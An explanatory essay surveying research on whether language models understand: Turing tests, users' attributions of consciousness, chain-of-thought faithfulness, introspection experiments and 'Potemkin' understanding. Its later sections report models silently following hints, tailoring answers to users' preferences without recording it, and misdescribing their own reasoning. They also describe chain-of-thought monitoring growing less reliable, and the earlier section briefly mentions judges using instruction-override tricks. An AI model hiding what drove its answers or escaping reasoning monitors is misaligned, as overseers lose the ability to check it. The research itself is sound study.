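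*Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) reports three experiments with this design, two of which Jones and Bergen had released in 2025. For those two, they recruited 126 psychology students at the University of California San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each person played eight games, four as the judge and four as the human whom the judge had to identify. The judge had up to five minutes to question the human and the machine in side-by-side chat windows. The software delayed the machine's messages according to their length so that speed would not give it away. The two experiments produced 1,023 games. A typical conversation had only eight messages, so judges usually saw about four replies from each partner.

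The machines were GPT-4.5, Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B, the older GPT-4o, and a version of ELIZA. Jones and Bergen tested GPT-4.5 and LLaMa with two prompts each. The basic prompt told the model that it was in a Turing test and should convince the judge that it was human, and gave it the rules and some recent news. The *persona* prompt also told the model to play an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. Jones and Bergen had tried five prompts and seven models beforehand and kept the combinations that did best. Their results therefore show what a well-chosen set-up can achieve, and a random combination of model and prompt would probably do worse.

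The table gives each machine's win rate, the share of games in which the judge picked it as the human. The last column comes from the third experiment.

| Machine and prompt | Students, 5 min | Online, 5 min | Both groups, 5 min | Online, 15 min |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona | 69% | 76% | 73% | – |
| GPT-5, persona | – | – | – | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1, persona | 45% | 65% | 56% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1, basic | 26% | 47% | 38% | – |
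| GPT-4.5, basic | 28% | 42% | 36% | – |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% | 17% |
| GPT-4o, basic | 17% | 25% | 21% | – |

Jones and Bergen count a machine as passing if its win rate is not significantly below 50%. Inattentive judges who guessed at random would also give it 50%, so the study included ELIZA as a check. Judges did well above chance against ELIZA, so they could notice an obvious difference. The result for GPT-4.5 with the persona doesn't depend on this check, because judges in both groups chose it over the actual human significantly more than 50% of the time. LLaMa's pass is less certain, because its 45% win rate among students comes from 108 games and is compatible with a true rate from about 36% to 55%.

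Whether a machine passes depends a good deal on the threshold, and Turing himself named a lower one. He predicted in 1950 that by about the year 2000 an average judge would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes. GPT-4.5 would have met that threshold even without the persona, and ELIZA came within three points of it among the online judges.

Jones and Bergen's third experiment extended the games from five minutes to fifteen. In it, 205 people from Prolific played 396 games, and the typical conversation ran to 22 messages. GPT-5 replaced GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had withdrawn. Both language models passed, as before, although GPT-5 was only marginally above chance. LLaMa's win rate was nine points lower than among the online judges who had five minutes, but chance could easily explain the difference. Judges in the five-minute games also did somewhat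 better against LLaMa when the conversation lasted longer. Fifteen-minute chats don't show that the models would pass in conversations lasting an afternoon, and Jones and Bergen suggest trying tests of an hour or more.

The result also depends on the conversations being typed. People did much better in *Human or Machine?* (2026), which tested systems that listen to speech and answer in speech. The human judges classified 73% of the dialogues correctly, and 84% of those between a person and a machine. A voice gives a judge more evidence than text does, and a system can fail on intonation even when its words are good.

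### What the judges looked for

The judges in San Diego mostly made small talk, whereas Turing had imagined a judge asking about poetry, chess and arithmetic. They asked about their partners' day, job or other personal details in 61% of the five-minute games, and about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences in 50%. They tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. When they explained their verdicts, they most often cited linguistic style (27%), such as a typo, followed by the flow of the conversation (23%), and some wrote that they could "just tell".

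Judges were most accurate with two approaches that they rarely used. One was to say something bizarre, such as a string of random letters, and the other was to use a known trick for overriding a model's instructions, such as telling it to ignore everything it had been told before. Because so few judges tried these approaches, it is hard to know whether they worked or whether the people who tried them were better judges. Asking about the weather or about human experiences was among the least effective approaches. Jones and Bergen point out that people have written a great deal about being in love or feeling the wind on their faces, and that a model trained on that writing can easily produce more of it.

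Judges were often right when they decided that a partner must be human because it didn't know something "that any AI should know". To pass as human, a language model therefore has to hide most of what it can do. Judges' expectations of AI also helped ELIZA. Some thought it was human because it seemed sarcastic, and one remarked that an AI would not be so rude. These judges chose ELIZA because it didn't behave like the polite, helpful assistants that had shaped their idea of AI, not because they found its replies clever.

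That also helps explain how a machine can seem more human than a person. Judges compare both partners with their own idea of what people are like, and a real student who answers briefly or formally may fit that idea less well than a model told to play a shy teenager who uses a lot of slang. Jones and Bergen wonder whether the human participants would have done as well as GPT-4.5 if told to play the same part.

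### A Finnish test

The American results might not carry over to other languages. The web contains far less Finnish than English, and everyday spoken Finnish differs markedly from the written standard. For *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) therefore preregistered a prediction that Finnish judges would identify a language model more often than chance. They ran the test in May 2026 with ChatGPT 5.2.

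Their set-up gave judges more time and a more structured comparison. A judge typed a question, the software sent it to another participant and to the model, and both answers appeared together. The judge picked the answer they thought was human, rated their confidence and gave a reason, then asked another question. Each judge had to do this at least three times before giving a final verdict, and games lasted between 30 and 100 minutes. The software also gave the model the approximate length of the human's answer, which removed length as a clue and may have helped the model.

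Sixty-six people registered and 36 finished. In their final verdicts, 17 judges were right, 16 were wrong, and 3 were so unsure that Segersven and Henttonen counted them as undecided. The prediction failed, and the model passed by the criterion set beforehand. But 36 games is a very small sample. With 17 of 33 decided verdicts right, the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 34% to about 69%. Even if Finnish judges could identify the model two times out of three, a study this small might not show it. The result rules out easy detection, but it can't establish that judges do no better than chance.

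The 178 individual questions give a more detailed picture. Segersven and Henttonen sorted the judges' reasons into types and scored each type from −1, where every identification was wrong, to +1, where every one was right. Reasons about language, such as grammar, slang or spelling, scored −0.35, so judges who relied on them did clearly worse than guessing. Reasons about personal memories, tastes and feelings scored +0.14. Questions that probed the known limits and habits of language models scored highest, at +0.29, but there were only 24 of them, and the result falls just short of statistical significance.

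The belief that misled judges most was that colloquial Finnish was a sign that a person had written the answer. Judges relied on it in 23 rounds, and only 2 of those verdicts were correct. In the example Segersven and Henttonen give, a judge asks what advice each partner would give to their ten-year-old self. One answer is general and chatty, while the other recommends starting to exercise earlier and buying Bitcoin at eighteen. The judge picks the chatty one as human because it has a missing comma and a spoken verb form. Judging by language had been the most reliable way to catch human impostors in earlier games of this kind, in which people pretended to belong to a group they were not part of.

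Segersven and Henttonen conclude that the outcome depends partly on AI literacy, or how well judges know what current systems can do. In the San Diego study, however, neither knowledge of language models nor frequent use of chatbots predicted accuracy. Both findings can be true if people can use a chatbot every day, see only its assistant voice, and never learn how well it can drop that voice.

Segersven and Henttonen cite a 2025 study by Segersven and Ilkka Arminen in which a language model handled climbing slang and facts fluently but could not talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training. That seems to contradict the American finding that questions about human experience are ineffective. One possible explanation is that many people write about love, but fewer write about what climbing does to their hands and their nerve, and a judge who climbs can tell what is missing. The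 result fits the view that text supplies some kinds of grounding better than others. A newer model might do better, though, and one study is not enough to establish a fixed limit.

### What users attribute to chatbots

Judges in a Turing test try to detect a machine, but ordinary users of ChatGPT already know they are talking to one, so the question is what they think the machine is like.

In an early survey that journalists often cite, published in 2024, Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming asked 300 people in the United States whether ChatGPT could have subjective experience. According to the University of Waterloo, where Colombatto works, two-thirds attributed some degree of consciousness to it, and people who used it more were more likely to do so. The survey doesn't show whether heavy use leads people to see a mind in a chatbot or whether people who already see one use it more.

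In the summer of 2024, Colombatto, Birch and Fleming put the same question to a larger sample of 410 American adults. Their paper, *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models* (2025), reports how participants rated ChatGPT from 1 ("clearly does not have conscious experiences") to 100 ("clearly has conscious experiences"). The median answer was 6, so most participants thought consciousness very unlikely. Although 57% chose a number higher than 1, that figure counts an answer of 2 the same as an answer of 100, so it doesn't show that most people think ChatGPT is conscious.

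They rated thinking much higher. On the same kind of scale, abilities such as reasoning, knowing and planning averaged 59, while feelings such as fear, pleasure and guilt averaged 12. This roughly matches the distinction between functional and conscious understanding, and it suggests that laypeople do not confuse the two as readily as commentators sometimes fear.

The participants also answered general-knowledge questions, such as whether Colombia or Germany has more people, and could change their answers after seeing what they believed was ChatGPT's choice. Those who rated its intelligence highly followed the advice more often, while those who credited it with feelings followed it slightly less. The advice actually came from earlier human participants and was correct about 62% of the time, the same as the participants' own first answers, so following it did not improve their accuracy.

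Heavier users give more striking answers. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), from Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center, reports a May 2026 survey of 1,000 Americans who use chatbots for social, emotional or personal purposes, a group that makes up 27% of adult internet users. In the survey, 43% agreed that AI "understands me as a person", and 39% that it understands them better than most people do. Only 31% called their chatbot a friend, so some evidently feel understood by something they regard as a tool.

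It is hard to tell what these people mean by "understands me". In the same survey, 55% said that AI validates their feelings, and 35% said that their chatbot sometimes agrees with them too much. A reply that sympathetically restates a person's worry and takes her side can make her feel understood, much as ELIZA's replies did. A reply might also draw accurately on everything she has said and help her see her situation differently, which would be closer to functional understanding. The survey question does not distinguish between these kinds of reply.

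The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), a nonprofit that runs international surveys called Global Dialogues, has similar findings from a wider range of countries. CIP's *People are starting to believe that AI is conscious* reports that 36.3% of people had felt that an AI truly understood their emotions or seemed conscious. The question combines two different experiences, so the figure doesn't show how many people had each. Between 93% and 100% of respondents in Arabic-speaking regions agreed with a statement that AI is a well-oiled machine without consciousness, compared with 19% to 22% in Southern Europe. But CIP describes one round of the Dialogues as covering about 1,058 people in 70 countries, an average of about fifteen per country, and in groups that small, differences this large could be due in large part to who happened to answer.

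People may not believe what they tell a survey. Peters distinguishes ten attitudes that someone who says "ChatGPT is conscious" could have. Somebody might say it because it seems to be the expected answer, or to show loyalty to an online community of chatbot fans. Others imagine that the chatbot is conscious, as a reader does with a character in a novel, while believing that it isn't. Only some of the ten attitudes are beliefs, and only two are delusions. *The Embodied Hijack*, which reviews research on attributing consciousness to chatbots, cites a systematic review that found users ascribing beliefs and intentions to systems that they say have none. So a survey can overstate how much people believe, on reflection, that a chatbot is conscious, and also understate how much they treat it as having a mind in practice.

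### What raises the attribution

Experiments show that users' impressions of a chatbot can depend on more than what it can do, which makes even a large number of them weaker evidence. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 470 Americans without special knowledge of AI to watch one of three short videos or no video. The videos had the same introduction, narrator and explanation of how language models learn from data. They differed in one part, which presented the models as machines, tools or companions.

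Afterwards the participants rated, from 1 to 7, how much they thought language models had each of 40 mental capacities. Those who had seen the companion video gave an average rating of 2.76, and the others 2.40. The gap was about half a point for both cognitive capacities such as reasoning (5.00 against 4.47) and emotional ones (2.15 against 1.62), but there was no gap for bodily ones such as getting tired. The overall gap remained when Chen, Kim and colleagues left out the five capacities mentioned in the companion video, and they found it again nine months later with 604 new participants. An effect of half a point is modest, but the video lasted less than five minutes, and no participant had seen a language model do anything new.

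The wording of a chatbot's replies also affects how conscious it seems. *AI models as consciousness attributors* describes an earlier survey in which self-reflection and emotional expression in a dialogue did more to make a model seem conscious than apparent knowledge did. For some respondents, the same cue made the model seem less conscious. *Attribution of consciousness to non-human animals* mentions phrases such as "I might be wrong", an emotional tone and references to a personal past as cues that make people more likely to attribute consciousness. It also describes a Google engineer who announced in 2022 that LaMDA, a conversational model the company was developing, was sentient. LaMDA's talk of emotions and morality persuaded him even though he worked with the technology.

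When CIP's surveys asked what would convince people that an AI was conscious, 58.3% chose adaptive behaviour, such as a change of tone or an unprompted question, and 36.5% chose statements of empathy. Zarinah Agnew, CIP's research director, lists examples from respondents, including "She understood exactly what I meant" followed by praise for the suggestions that came next. Adapting to what somebody has said is at least relevant to understanding it. But developers can train a model to ask curious questions or admit uncertainty, so "I might be wrong" mostly shows how they wanted the model to talk. Finding out whether the model can tell when it is wrong requires a different kind of test.

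### What a pass is evidence of

Jones and Bergen describe the Turing test as a measure of *substitutability*, whether a system can stand in for a person without the other party noticing. Their experiments show that this is possible in typed conversations of five to fifteen minutes with laypeople. If anything, the experiments understate it, because the judges knew that one partner was a machine and were trying to identify it, while someone answering a stranger's message usually isn't. The practical consequences don't depend on what the machine understands. For example, a fraudster who wants thousands of people to trust a fake admirer only needs them to mistake the machine for a person. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Jones advises people to be much less confident that a stranger online is human.

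A pass is harder to interpret as evidence of understanding. GPT-4.5 won 73% of its games with the persona prompt and 36% without it. Its weights were the same in both cases, and both prompts supplied the recent news and the rules. Telling the model to be shy and use slang did not change what it understood about tides or anything else outside the game. Since the result can change from a clear failure to a clear win while that understanding stays the same, it mostly measures something else.

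Bergen suggests that the models can appear human but may be less able to work out what that requires. The Finnish test bears on this because Segersven and Henttonen described the experiment to a model and asked it to propose a prompt, rather than writing a persona themselves. The model proposed a young Finnish adult who types quickly on a phone, forgets details, dodges some questions and avoids lists and constant friendly agreement. The researchers added only the instruction about length, and ChatGPT 5.2 passed with that prompt. The sample is small and the model is newer than the ones tested in San Diego, but the proposal is a good analysis of what makes assistants recognizable as machines. A system that can produce it has captured a fair amount about how people write and what they expect from a machine.

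The better argument for taking the test seriously is that passing as someone you are not is difficult. Segersven and Henttonen work in a line of sociological research in which people try to pass as members of groups they don't belong to. Even second-generation Finnish Somalis, who had grown up in Finland, found it hard to pass as majority Finns. Someone who succeeds normally has knowledge that comes only from long contact with the group. Segersven and Henttonen therefore think that Searle and Block underrate how much competence good conversation takes. In Jones and Bergen's design, a machine has to seem more human than about half the real people it is compared with, and they doubt that superficial tricks alone could achieve that.

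The comparison with human impostors only partly applies to models, because a model can learn to sound Finnish from text written by millions of Finns, while a person has to live among them. Judges' mistakes about what the model could write also contributed a good deal to its success in Finland. The argument from Jones and Bergen's design is weaker too when so many judges decide on style, since a stylistic trick can then beat a real person. But tricks like ELIZA's have limited success. When judges had fifteen minutes to talk, they chose ELIZA in 17% of games and GPT-5 in 59%. To close that gap, a program has to follow what the other person means, answer the question that was asked and stay consistent over about twenty messages. These are real abilities that amount to some functional understanding of conversation.

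They have little to do with the subjects of the conversation. A judge could have asked both partners what would happen to the tides if the Moon circled the Earth in a day, and then followed up on the answers. Turing's format allows such questions, and they would have a much better likelihood ratio than small talk. Judges seldom asked them, and a machine that answered well might have been identified as a machine, because most people would not know the answer.

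## What models say about their own reasoning

A user who doubts that a chatbot understands the tides can ask it how it arrived at its explanation. Teachers ask pupils the same question, because the working often reveals a mistake that a correct answer hides. Chatbots also offer such accounts unasked, in phrases like "I see what you mean" or "here is how I worked it out". If the model produced these phrases by inspecting its own processing, they would be better evidence of understanding than the rest of its text.

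Training gives little reason to expect a model's account of its reasoning to match what the network computed. People often write about their own thinking, as when pupils show their working or programmers explain on forums how they found a bug. A model trained to predict this text learns what a person would write after "How did you get that?", which need not describe its own computation. The raters in assistant training can't see inside the network either, so a model would learn to write "I see what you mean" in the right places whether or not it was true. The phrase would then be almost no evidence of understanding, because its likelihood ratio would be close to 1. A model's account may still be true, but checking it takes independent knowledge of what the model did. Researchers can get this by tracing the model's internal computation or by planting something that they know influenced it.

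### How a model added 36 and 59

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a case in which a model gave a false account of its own reasoning. Anthropic, which makes Claude, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 without writing out any steps. The researchers identified *features*, patterns of activity inside the model that correspond to something recognisable, and traced how some features activated others.

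Researchers found two computations running in parallel when Claude added 36 and 59. One estimated the size of the answer, with features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 leading to a feature for a sum near 92. The other worked out only the last digit, going from a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 to a sum ending in 5. Neither gives the answer alone. Combined, they give Claude's answer of 95, the number closest to 92 that ends in 5.

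The researchers then asked Claude how it had got 95. It replied that it had added the ones to make 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. Schoolchildren learn this method, and it does give 95. But when the researchers traced how Claude got the answer in this conversation, they found the same two computations as before, not the carrying it described.

According to Anthropic, the model learned to do arithmetic separately from learning to explain it. It learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations people had written. Those explanations don't describe how a network can produce a sum in one go, so the model developed its own method during training, and nothing in training required its explanations to match that method.

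The false account is a weak reason to deny that Claude can add. The same last-digit feature was active in texts that contained no written sum. In one, it helped predict the year of a journal article from the volume number, 36. When the researchers replaced it with the feature for two numbers ending in 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. A method that also works on journal volumes has some of the generality of the EQUATION program, even though part of it is a memorised table of single-digit sums. Claude did not know its own method, and a user who believed its account would have got the right answer but misunderstood the model.

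This is one sum in one older model, and Anthropic says that its tools capture only a fraction of the computation, even for short prompts. But Anthropic's explanation of the mismatch applies to any skill that a network performs differently from how people describe it.

### Hints that the reasoning leaves out

Claude gave its account of the sum after answering. Many newer models write a *chain of thought* first, working on the problem in text before they answer, and developers train these "reasoning models" largely by rewarding good final answers. A chain of thought is more likely to be informative than an account given afterwards, because the written steps feed into everything the model writes next and so can be part of how it reaches the answer, though they aren't always. When Claude worked out the square root of 0.64 in writing, Anthropic found features for the intermediate step, the square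 root of 64, but when Claude claimed to have calculated the cosine of a large number, the researchers found no evidence of any calculation.

Researchers call a chain of thought *faithful* if it reflects what actually led to the answer. They usually test this by asking a model a multiple-choice question, then asking it again with a hint that points to a wrong option, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours it. If the model switches to that option, the hint probably caused the switch, and the researchers check whether the chain of thought mentions the hint. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran the best-known version in 2025, with six kinds of hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where it had followed one, and DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, did so in 39%.

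In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) repeated the test with 498 questions on 12 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The models switched to the hinted answer 10,276 times, and Claude Sonnet 4 judged that they had acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of those cases. Young also used a second method, searching for phrases that signal an acknowledgement and passing unclear cases to a panel of three other models. The table gives rounded results for seven of the 12 models, alongside the 2025 results.

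| Model | Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025 | Young, Claude as judge | Young, second method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 25% | – | – |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 39% | 75% | 95% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | – | 90% | 98% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | – | 85% | 95% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B-Think | – | 81% | 72% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | – | 68% | 99% |
| QwQ-32B | – | 56% | 67% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | – | 40% | 37% |

These rates depend heavily on the method of measurement. Young suggests that DeepSeek-R1 did so much better than in 2025 because the new hints were more explicit and the judge applied a broader criterion, and perhaps because its developer had updated the model. Qwen3.5-27B looks mediocre by one method and almost perfect by the other. So the figures can't support a precise ranking, but every model failed to mention some of the hints it had followed. Model size made little difference, but the type of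 hint mattered more. The models acknowledged 79.4% of the hints that claimed to come from unauthorised access to the answer key, but only 35.5% of those that said the model had given the same answer before.

Users often read only the final answer, which reveals less than the chain of thought. By a rough keyword count, about 87.5% of the chains of thought mentioned the hint, compared with 28.6% of the final answers. Young takes this as a sign that the models suppress acknowledgement of the hint, but brevity could explain part of the gap, since a short answer leaves out most of the reasoning. In either case, users who read only the answer are misled about where it came from.

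Assistants encounter clues to their users' opinions more often than tips from professors. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) gave 15 newer open-weight models divisive questions, such as how a county board should vote on resettling Afghan refugees. The models also received signs of the user's preference, stated or implied, either in the user's message or in material returned by a software tool, such as emails.

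When models took the user's side, every one was less likely to have written down a decision to tailor its answer if the signs of the user's preference came from a tool rather than a message. The difference ranged from 8 to 77 percentage points. Every model also recorded the decision less often when it had to infer the preference. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning changed the gap between messages and tools by at most 7 points.

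Some of these omissions may be innocent. Each question had two sides, and the answers matched the user's side about half the time, so some matches were probably coincidences with no decision to record. Gema and colleagues reduced this problem by counting only questions on which the model took no firm side when the signs were absent. But if signs from tools had less influence, coincidence could still explain part of the gap.

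Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that the hint test treats incomplete accounts as false ones. A model's computation involves a huge number of operations, and any paragraph about it has to leave most of them out. They took chains of thought from small models that had failed the test and replaced each with three dots. In many settings this changed more than 20% of the answers, and in one setting 60%. The text had therefore contributed to those answers, although it never mentioned the hint.

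They also sampled many chains of thought for the same question. One model mentioned the professor's hint at least once in sixteen attempts about 90% of the time. The other two models stayed below 50%, and extra attempts hardly increased mentions of other types of hint. This supports their distinction for some hints, but a reader normally sees only one attempt. An account can also mislead even if every line is true, because it may omit what decided the answer.

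*CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"*, from the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, recommends treating a chain of thought as a scratchpad for remembering and planning, not as a narrative about the model's reasoning. A model can copy an answer letter from a hint without writing out any steps, so the copying may not show up on the scratchpad. But if a model can't solve a problem without writing down intermediate results, some of those results have to appear there.

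Explanations can also help predict what a model will do. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) tested this by giving a second model the first model's explanation of one answer, for example about a patient's risk of heart disease, and having it predict the first model's answer to a related question. The explanations improved the predictions for every model tested and contained some information that an outside observer could not have supplied. A chain of thought can therefore be useful evidence about a model's behaviour, even though its failure to mention an influence is weak evidence that the influence was absent.

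### Why written reasoning is becoming less informative

AI companies monitor chains of thought to catch models misbehaving. In July 2025, Nolan reported in *Researchers from top AI labs ... warn they may be losing the ability to understand advanced AI models* that 40 researchers had warned there was "no guarantee" this visibility into models' reasoning would last. A little over a year later, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that the visibility was getting worse.

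Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, first explains why the method worked. OpenAI rewarded the results of the reasoning and tried not to reward or penalise the reasoning itself, so training gave a model no direct incentive to conceal anything there. He then gives three reasons why the company can rely on it less and less:

1. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people, exchanges with other AIs and the use of tools. Developers have to supervise many of these interactions, which blurs the boundary around the unsupervised text.
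2. Models are getting better at reasoning about their own reasoning and at manipulating it.
3. Better pretraining has made models much more capable even when they write no reasoning at all.

Claude could add 36 and 59 without a scratchpad. The third reason is that as models become able to solve harder problems this way, a chain of thought needs to contain less of what produced the answer.

Pachocki, who calls for voluntary slowdowns in the same essay, cites OpenAI's internal evaluations but does not give their results. His statement is still fairly credible because he is reporting a weakness in chain-of-thought monitoring, which he describes as the company's "primary bet" for checking whether its alignment methods work.

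Fortune (2026) reported in September that OpenAI's Astra model uses a more efficient design in which part of the reasoning is not in natural language. If so, even an accurate written account of the model's reasoning would leave that part out. Outsiders have few figures for tracking such changes. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) found that no leading developer reports a comprehensive set of faithfulness tests, and that Anthropic and OpenAI, which report some, measure and present faithfulness differently.

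### Asking a model about an inserted concept

The hint tests check whether a model mentions something in its prompt. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, a 2025 paper by Jack Lindsey of Anthropic, tested whether models could report something present only in their internal activity. Lindsey recorded a model's activity just before it answered a request such as "Tell me about bread", then subtracted its average activity for other words, which left a pattern that represented bread. He added this pattern to the model's activity in a different conversation, where he had told the model he might inject a "thought" and asked whether it noticed one.

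To succeed, the model had to report an injected thought before writing anything related to the concept, and then name the concept correctly. The order matters because a model that had already written about bread could infer the injection from its own words. Imitation of human text can't explain a success either, since the model couldn't have learned from its training text which of 50 words the researcher had picked.

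Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best performers, succeeded in about 20% of trials when the injection was at the most effective strength and layer. Without an injection, the publicly available Claude models never reported one in 100 trials. That result is compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to about 3%, so a report of an injection is at least six or seven times as probable with an injection as without one. A denial is much weaker evidence, because the model usually denies noticing anything even when there is an injection.

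To test whether injections simply made the model more likely to answer yes, Lindsey injected the same patterns while asking unrelated questions that it normally answers with no. The number of yes answers did not rise. Random patterns worked less well than meaningful ones, succeeding in only 9 of 100 trials even at a greater strength. The explanation in the prompt also mattered. When he left it out and asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, 2 of 50 trials suggested introspection.

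Even the successful reports contain claims that nobody can check. In one, Claude said the injected pattern was overly intense and stood out unnaturally. Lindsey considers only the detection and the name of the concept verified, and says the rest may be embellishment.

Later studies support the basic finding but also show that the ability is fragile. Macar, Yang and colleagues, in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, also found moderate detection rates and no false alarms across varied prompts. Detection was strongest when the model was acting as an assistant, so they attribute the ability mainly to the training that follows pretraining. Experiments with large open-weight models suggest that detecting an injection and identifying it are separate abilities. Those models often detected an injection but could not identify it, and then guessed a common word such as "apple".

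*Latent Introspection* examined a model's internal activity as well as its replies. The model wrote that it had noticed no injection, but its internal activity showed clear signs of detection, which faded in the last layers. When the prompt included accurate information about how introspection in AI works, sensitivity to injections rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points. A model's denial can therefore be wrong even when the model contains the information needed for a correct report.

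Developers may be able to train models to report more accurately on their internal states, which would help people trying to understand the models. *Training Introspective Behavior* (2025) describes a model with seven billion parameters, small by current standards, that learned to name injected concepts, including ones absent from its training. But the injections were brief and artificial, and a model that can name an injected concept might still give a wrong account of how it adds numbers. None of these experiments tests whether the model feels anything.

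### How people explain themselves

People also give false accounts of their own thinking, which psychologists call *confabulation* when the speaker believes them. In an experiment that Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reported in 1977, shoppers chose the best of four pairs of stockings. The pairs were identical, but shoppers strongly favoured the one on the far right. No one gave its position as a reason, and when the experimenters suggested it, nearly everyone denied that position could have mattered. As in the hint tests, the explanations left out an influence that the experimenters had arranged.

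In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues asked people which of two photographed faces they found more attractive, then secretly handed them the other photograph and asked why they had picked it. Most failed to notice the swap and gave reasons, sometimes citing details found only in the face they had rejected. In a similar experiment, Lindsey forced Claude to answer "bread" where the word made no sense, then asked whether it had meant to. Claude normally called the word an accident. When he injected the pattern for bread into its activity before the word appeared, Claude more often accepted the word as intended and made up a reason for it. Injecting it afterwards did not have this effect, so Claude's answer seems to have depended on a record of what it had been about to write. This is a real form of self-monitoring, even though the reason Claude gave was false.

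These human failures are a good reason not to treat a false self-report as proof that a model doesn't understand its subject. The stocking experiment doesn't show that the shoppers knew nothing about stockings. People also recognise faces and speak grammatically without being able to say how, so a model that adds correctly but misdescribes its method is not unusual in that respect.

But the comparison doesn't make models' accounts as reliable as people's. The best-known human errors concern the hidden causes of preferences and judgements. Someone who has just carried the one in an addition can usually report it correctly, because she was aware of each step. Claude got this kind of report wrong. She also learned phrases such as "I see" partly by using them about her own experiences, while a model first encountered them in other people's writing. Lindsey's experiments show that a model's words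 can sometimes depend on its internal state in the right way. But in ordinary conversation, where nobody has injected a known concept, a user has no way to tell which reports depend on that state in the right way.

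## Tests of whether models can use what they can explain

A teacher who suspects that a pupil has memorised an explanation of the tides can ask what would happen if the Moon were twice as far away. Tidal forces shrink with the cube of the distance, so a pupil who understands the explanation can work out that the lunar tides would be about an eighth as strong. Researchers give language models problems of this kind, and the results don't depend on what a model writes about its own reasoning.

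### What makes a test informative

A test is informative if a model without understanding would probably fail it. New tests help, because training data includes many published tests and their answers. *Understanding Large Language Models* describes this problem in research on theory of mind, the ability to keep track of what other people believe. In a standard test for children, a character puts something away and leaves, somebody moves it, and the child has to say where the character will look for it. GPT-4 did as well as people on existing versions, which were probably in its training data. On tests that researchers wrote from scratch, it did about ten percentage points worse than people in one study and about as well as six-year-olds in another.

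Researchers can test whether a model transfers what it knows by changing a familiar problem. In one classic story, a character finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate", can't see inside, and expects chocolate. The psychologist Tomer Ullman made the bag transparent, so that the character could see the popcorn. He found many cases in which GPT-3.5 passed the original test but answered the new version as though nothing had changed. The model seemed to have learned the pattern of the story and nothing about beliefs. But other researchers later found that many such errors disappeared when the story stated that people can see into a transparent bag, so in those cases the model's mistake was failing to infer that the character could see inside.

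Researchers can also ask a model related questions and check whether its answers are consistent. If it calls a poem a haiku in one conversation and denies it in another, researchers can tell that one answer is wrong without deciding which. Problems with checkable answers, such as puzzles whose moves a program can check, remove the influence of a judge's impressions. Many judges in the Turing tests based their decisions on style, which has no effect on such a program.

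A run of right answers can mislead if the test allows a way of getting them without the ability being tested. In the early 1900s, a horse called Clever Hans seemed to do arithmetic, tapping out the answers with his hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Hans was watching the questioner, whose posture changed slightly when the taps reached the right number. When the questioner didn't know the answer, Hans usually got it wrong.

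In a Quanta Magazine podcast interview, *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), Melanie Mitchell, who reviewed the debate over understanding with David Krakauer in 2022, treats the horse as a cautionary tale. She argues that researchers lack adequate methods for measuring machine cognition, and that AI is an "alien intelligence" that works in non-human ways. She recommends adapting the methods psychologists use with babies and animals. These methods suit language models because they don't rely on the subject's explanations, which babies can't give and models give too readily to prove much.

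### Potemkin understanding

People who can define a concept correctly can usually use it too. Someone who can say that a haiku has three lines of five, seven and five syllables can normally recognise one. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) argue in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* that a correct definition is good evidence of understanding only because people misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways. A person who believes the pattern is five, eight and five will both define and write haiku wrongly, so the definition exposes the mistake. A model might define a haiku correctly and still get the poems wrong.

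They state the idea formally. An interpretation $f$ of a concept marks every possible definition or example as valid or invalid, and $f^*$ is the correct interpretation. A *keystone* $S$ is a minimal set of questions that people can answer correctly only if they have the correct interpretation. A model has *potemkin understanding* if

$$f(x) = f^*(x) \text{ for every } x \text{ in } S, \quad \text{but} \quad f \neq f^*.$$

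A model with Potemkin understanding of a concept correctly answers every question that would prove that a person understood it, yet gets the concept wrong elsewhere. The term refers to Potemkin villages, façades with nothing behind them.

Mancoridis and colleagues used definitions as their initial test of understanding. They asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias, and 94.2% of the definitions were correct. They then gave the models three kinds of task. In classification, a model had to say whether an example fit the concept. In generation, it had to write an example that met certain constraints, such as a theme or a required word. In editing, it had to change an example so that it fit the concept or no longer did.

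The table gives the share of tasks that each model got wrong after defining the concept correctly. Mancoridis and colleagues doubled the classification error rates so that random guessing would score 1. The table halves those figures to show the actual rates.

| Model | Classification | Generation | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 25% | 23% | 29% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 24% | 39% | 52% |
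| DeepSeek-V3 | 29% | 38% | 36% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 27% | 41% | 43% |
| GPT-4o | 27% | 38% | 35% |
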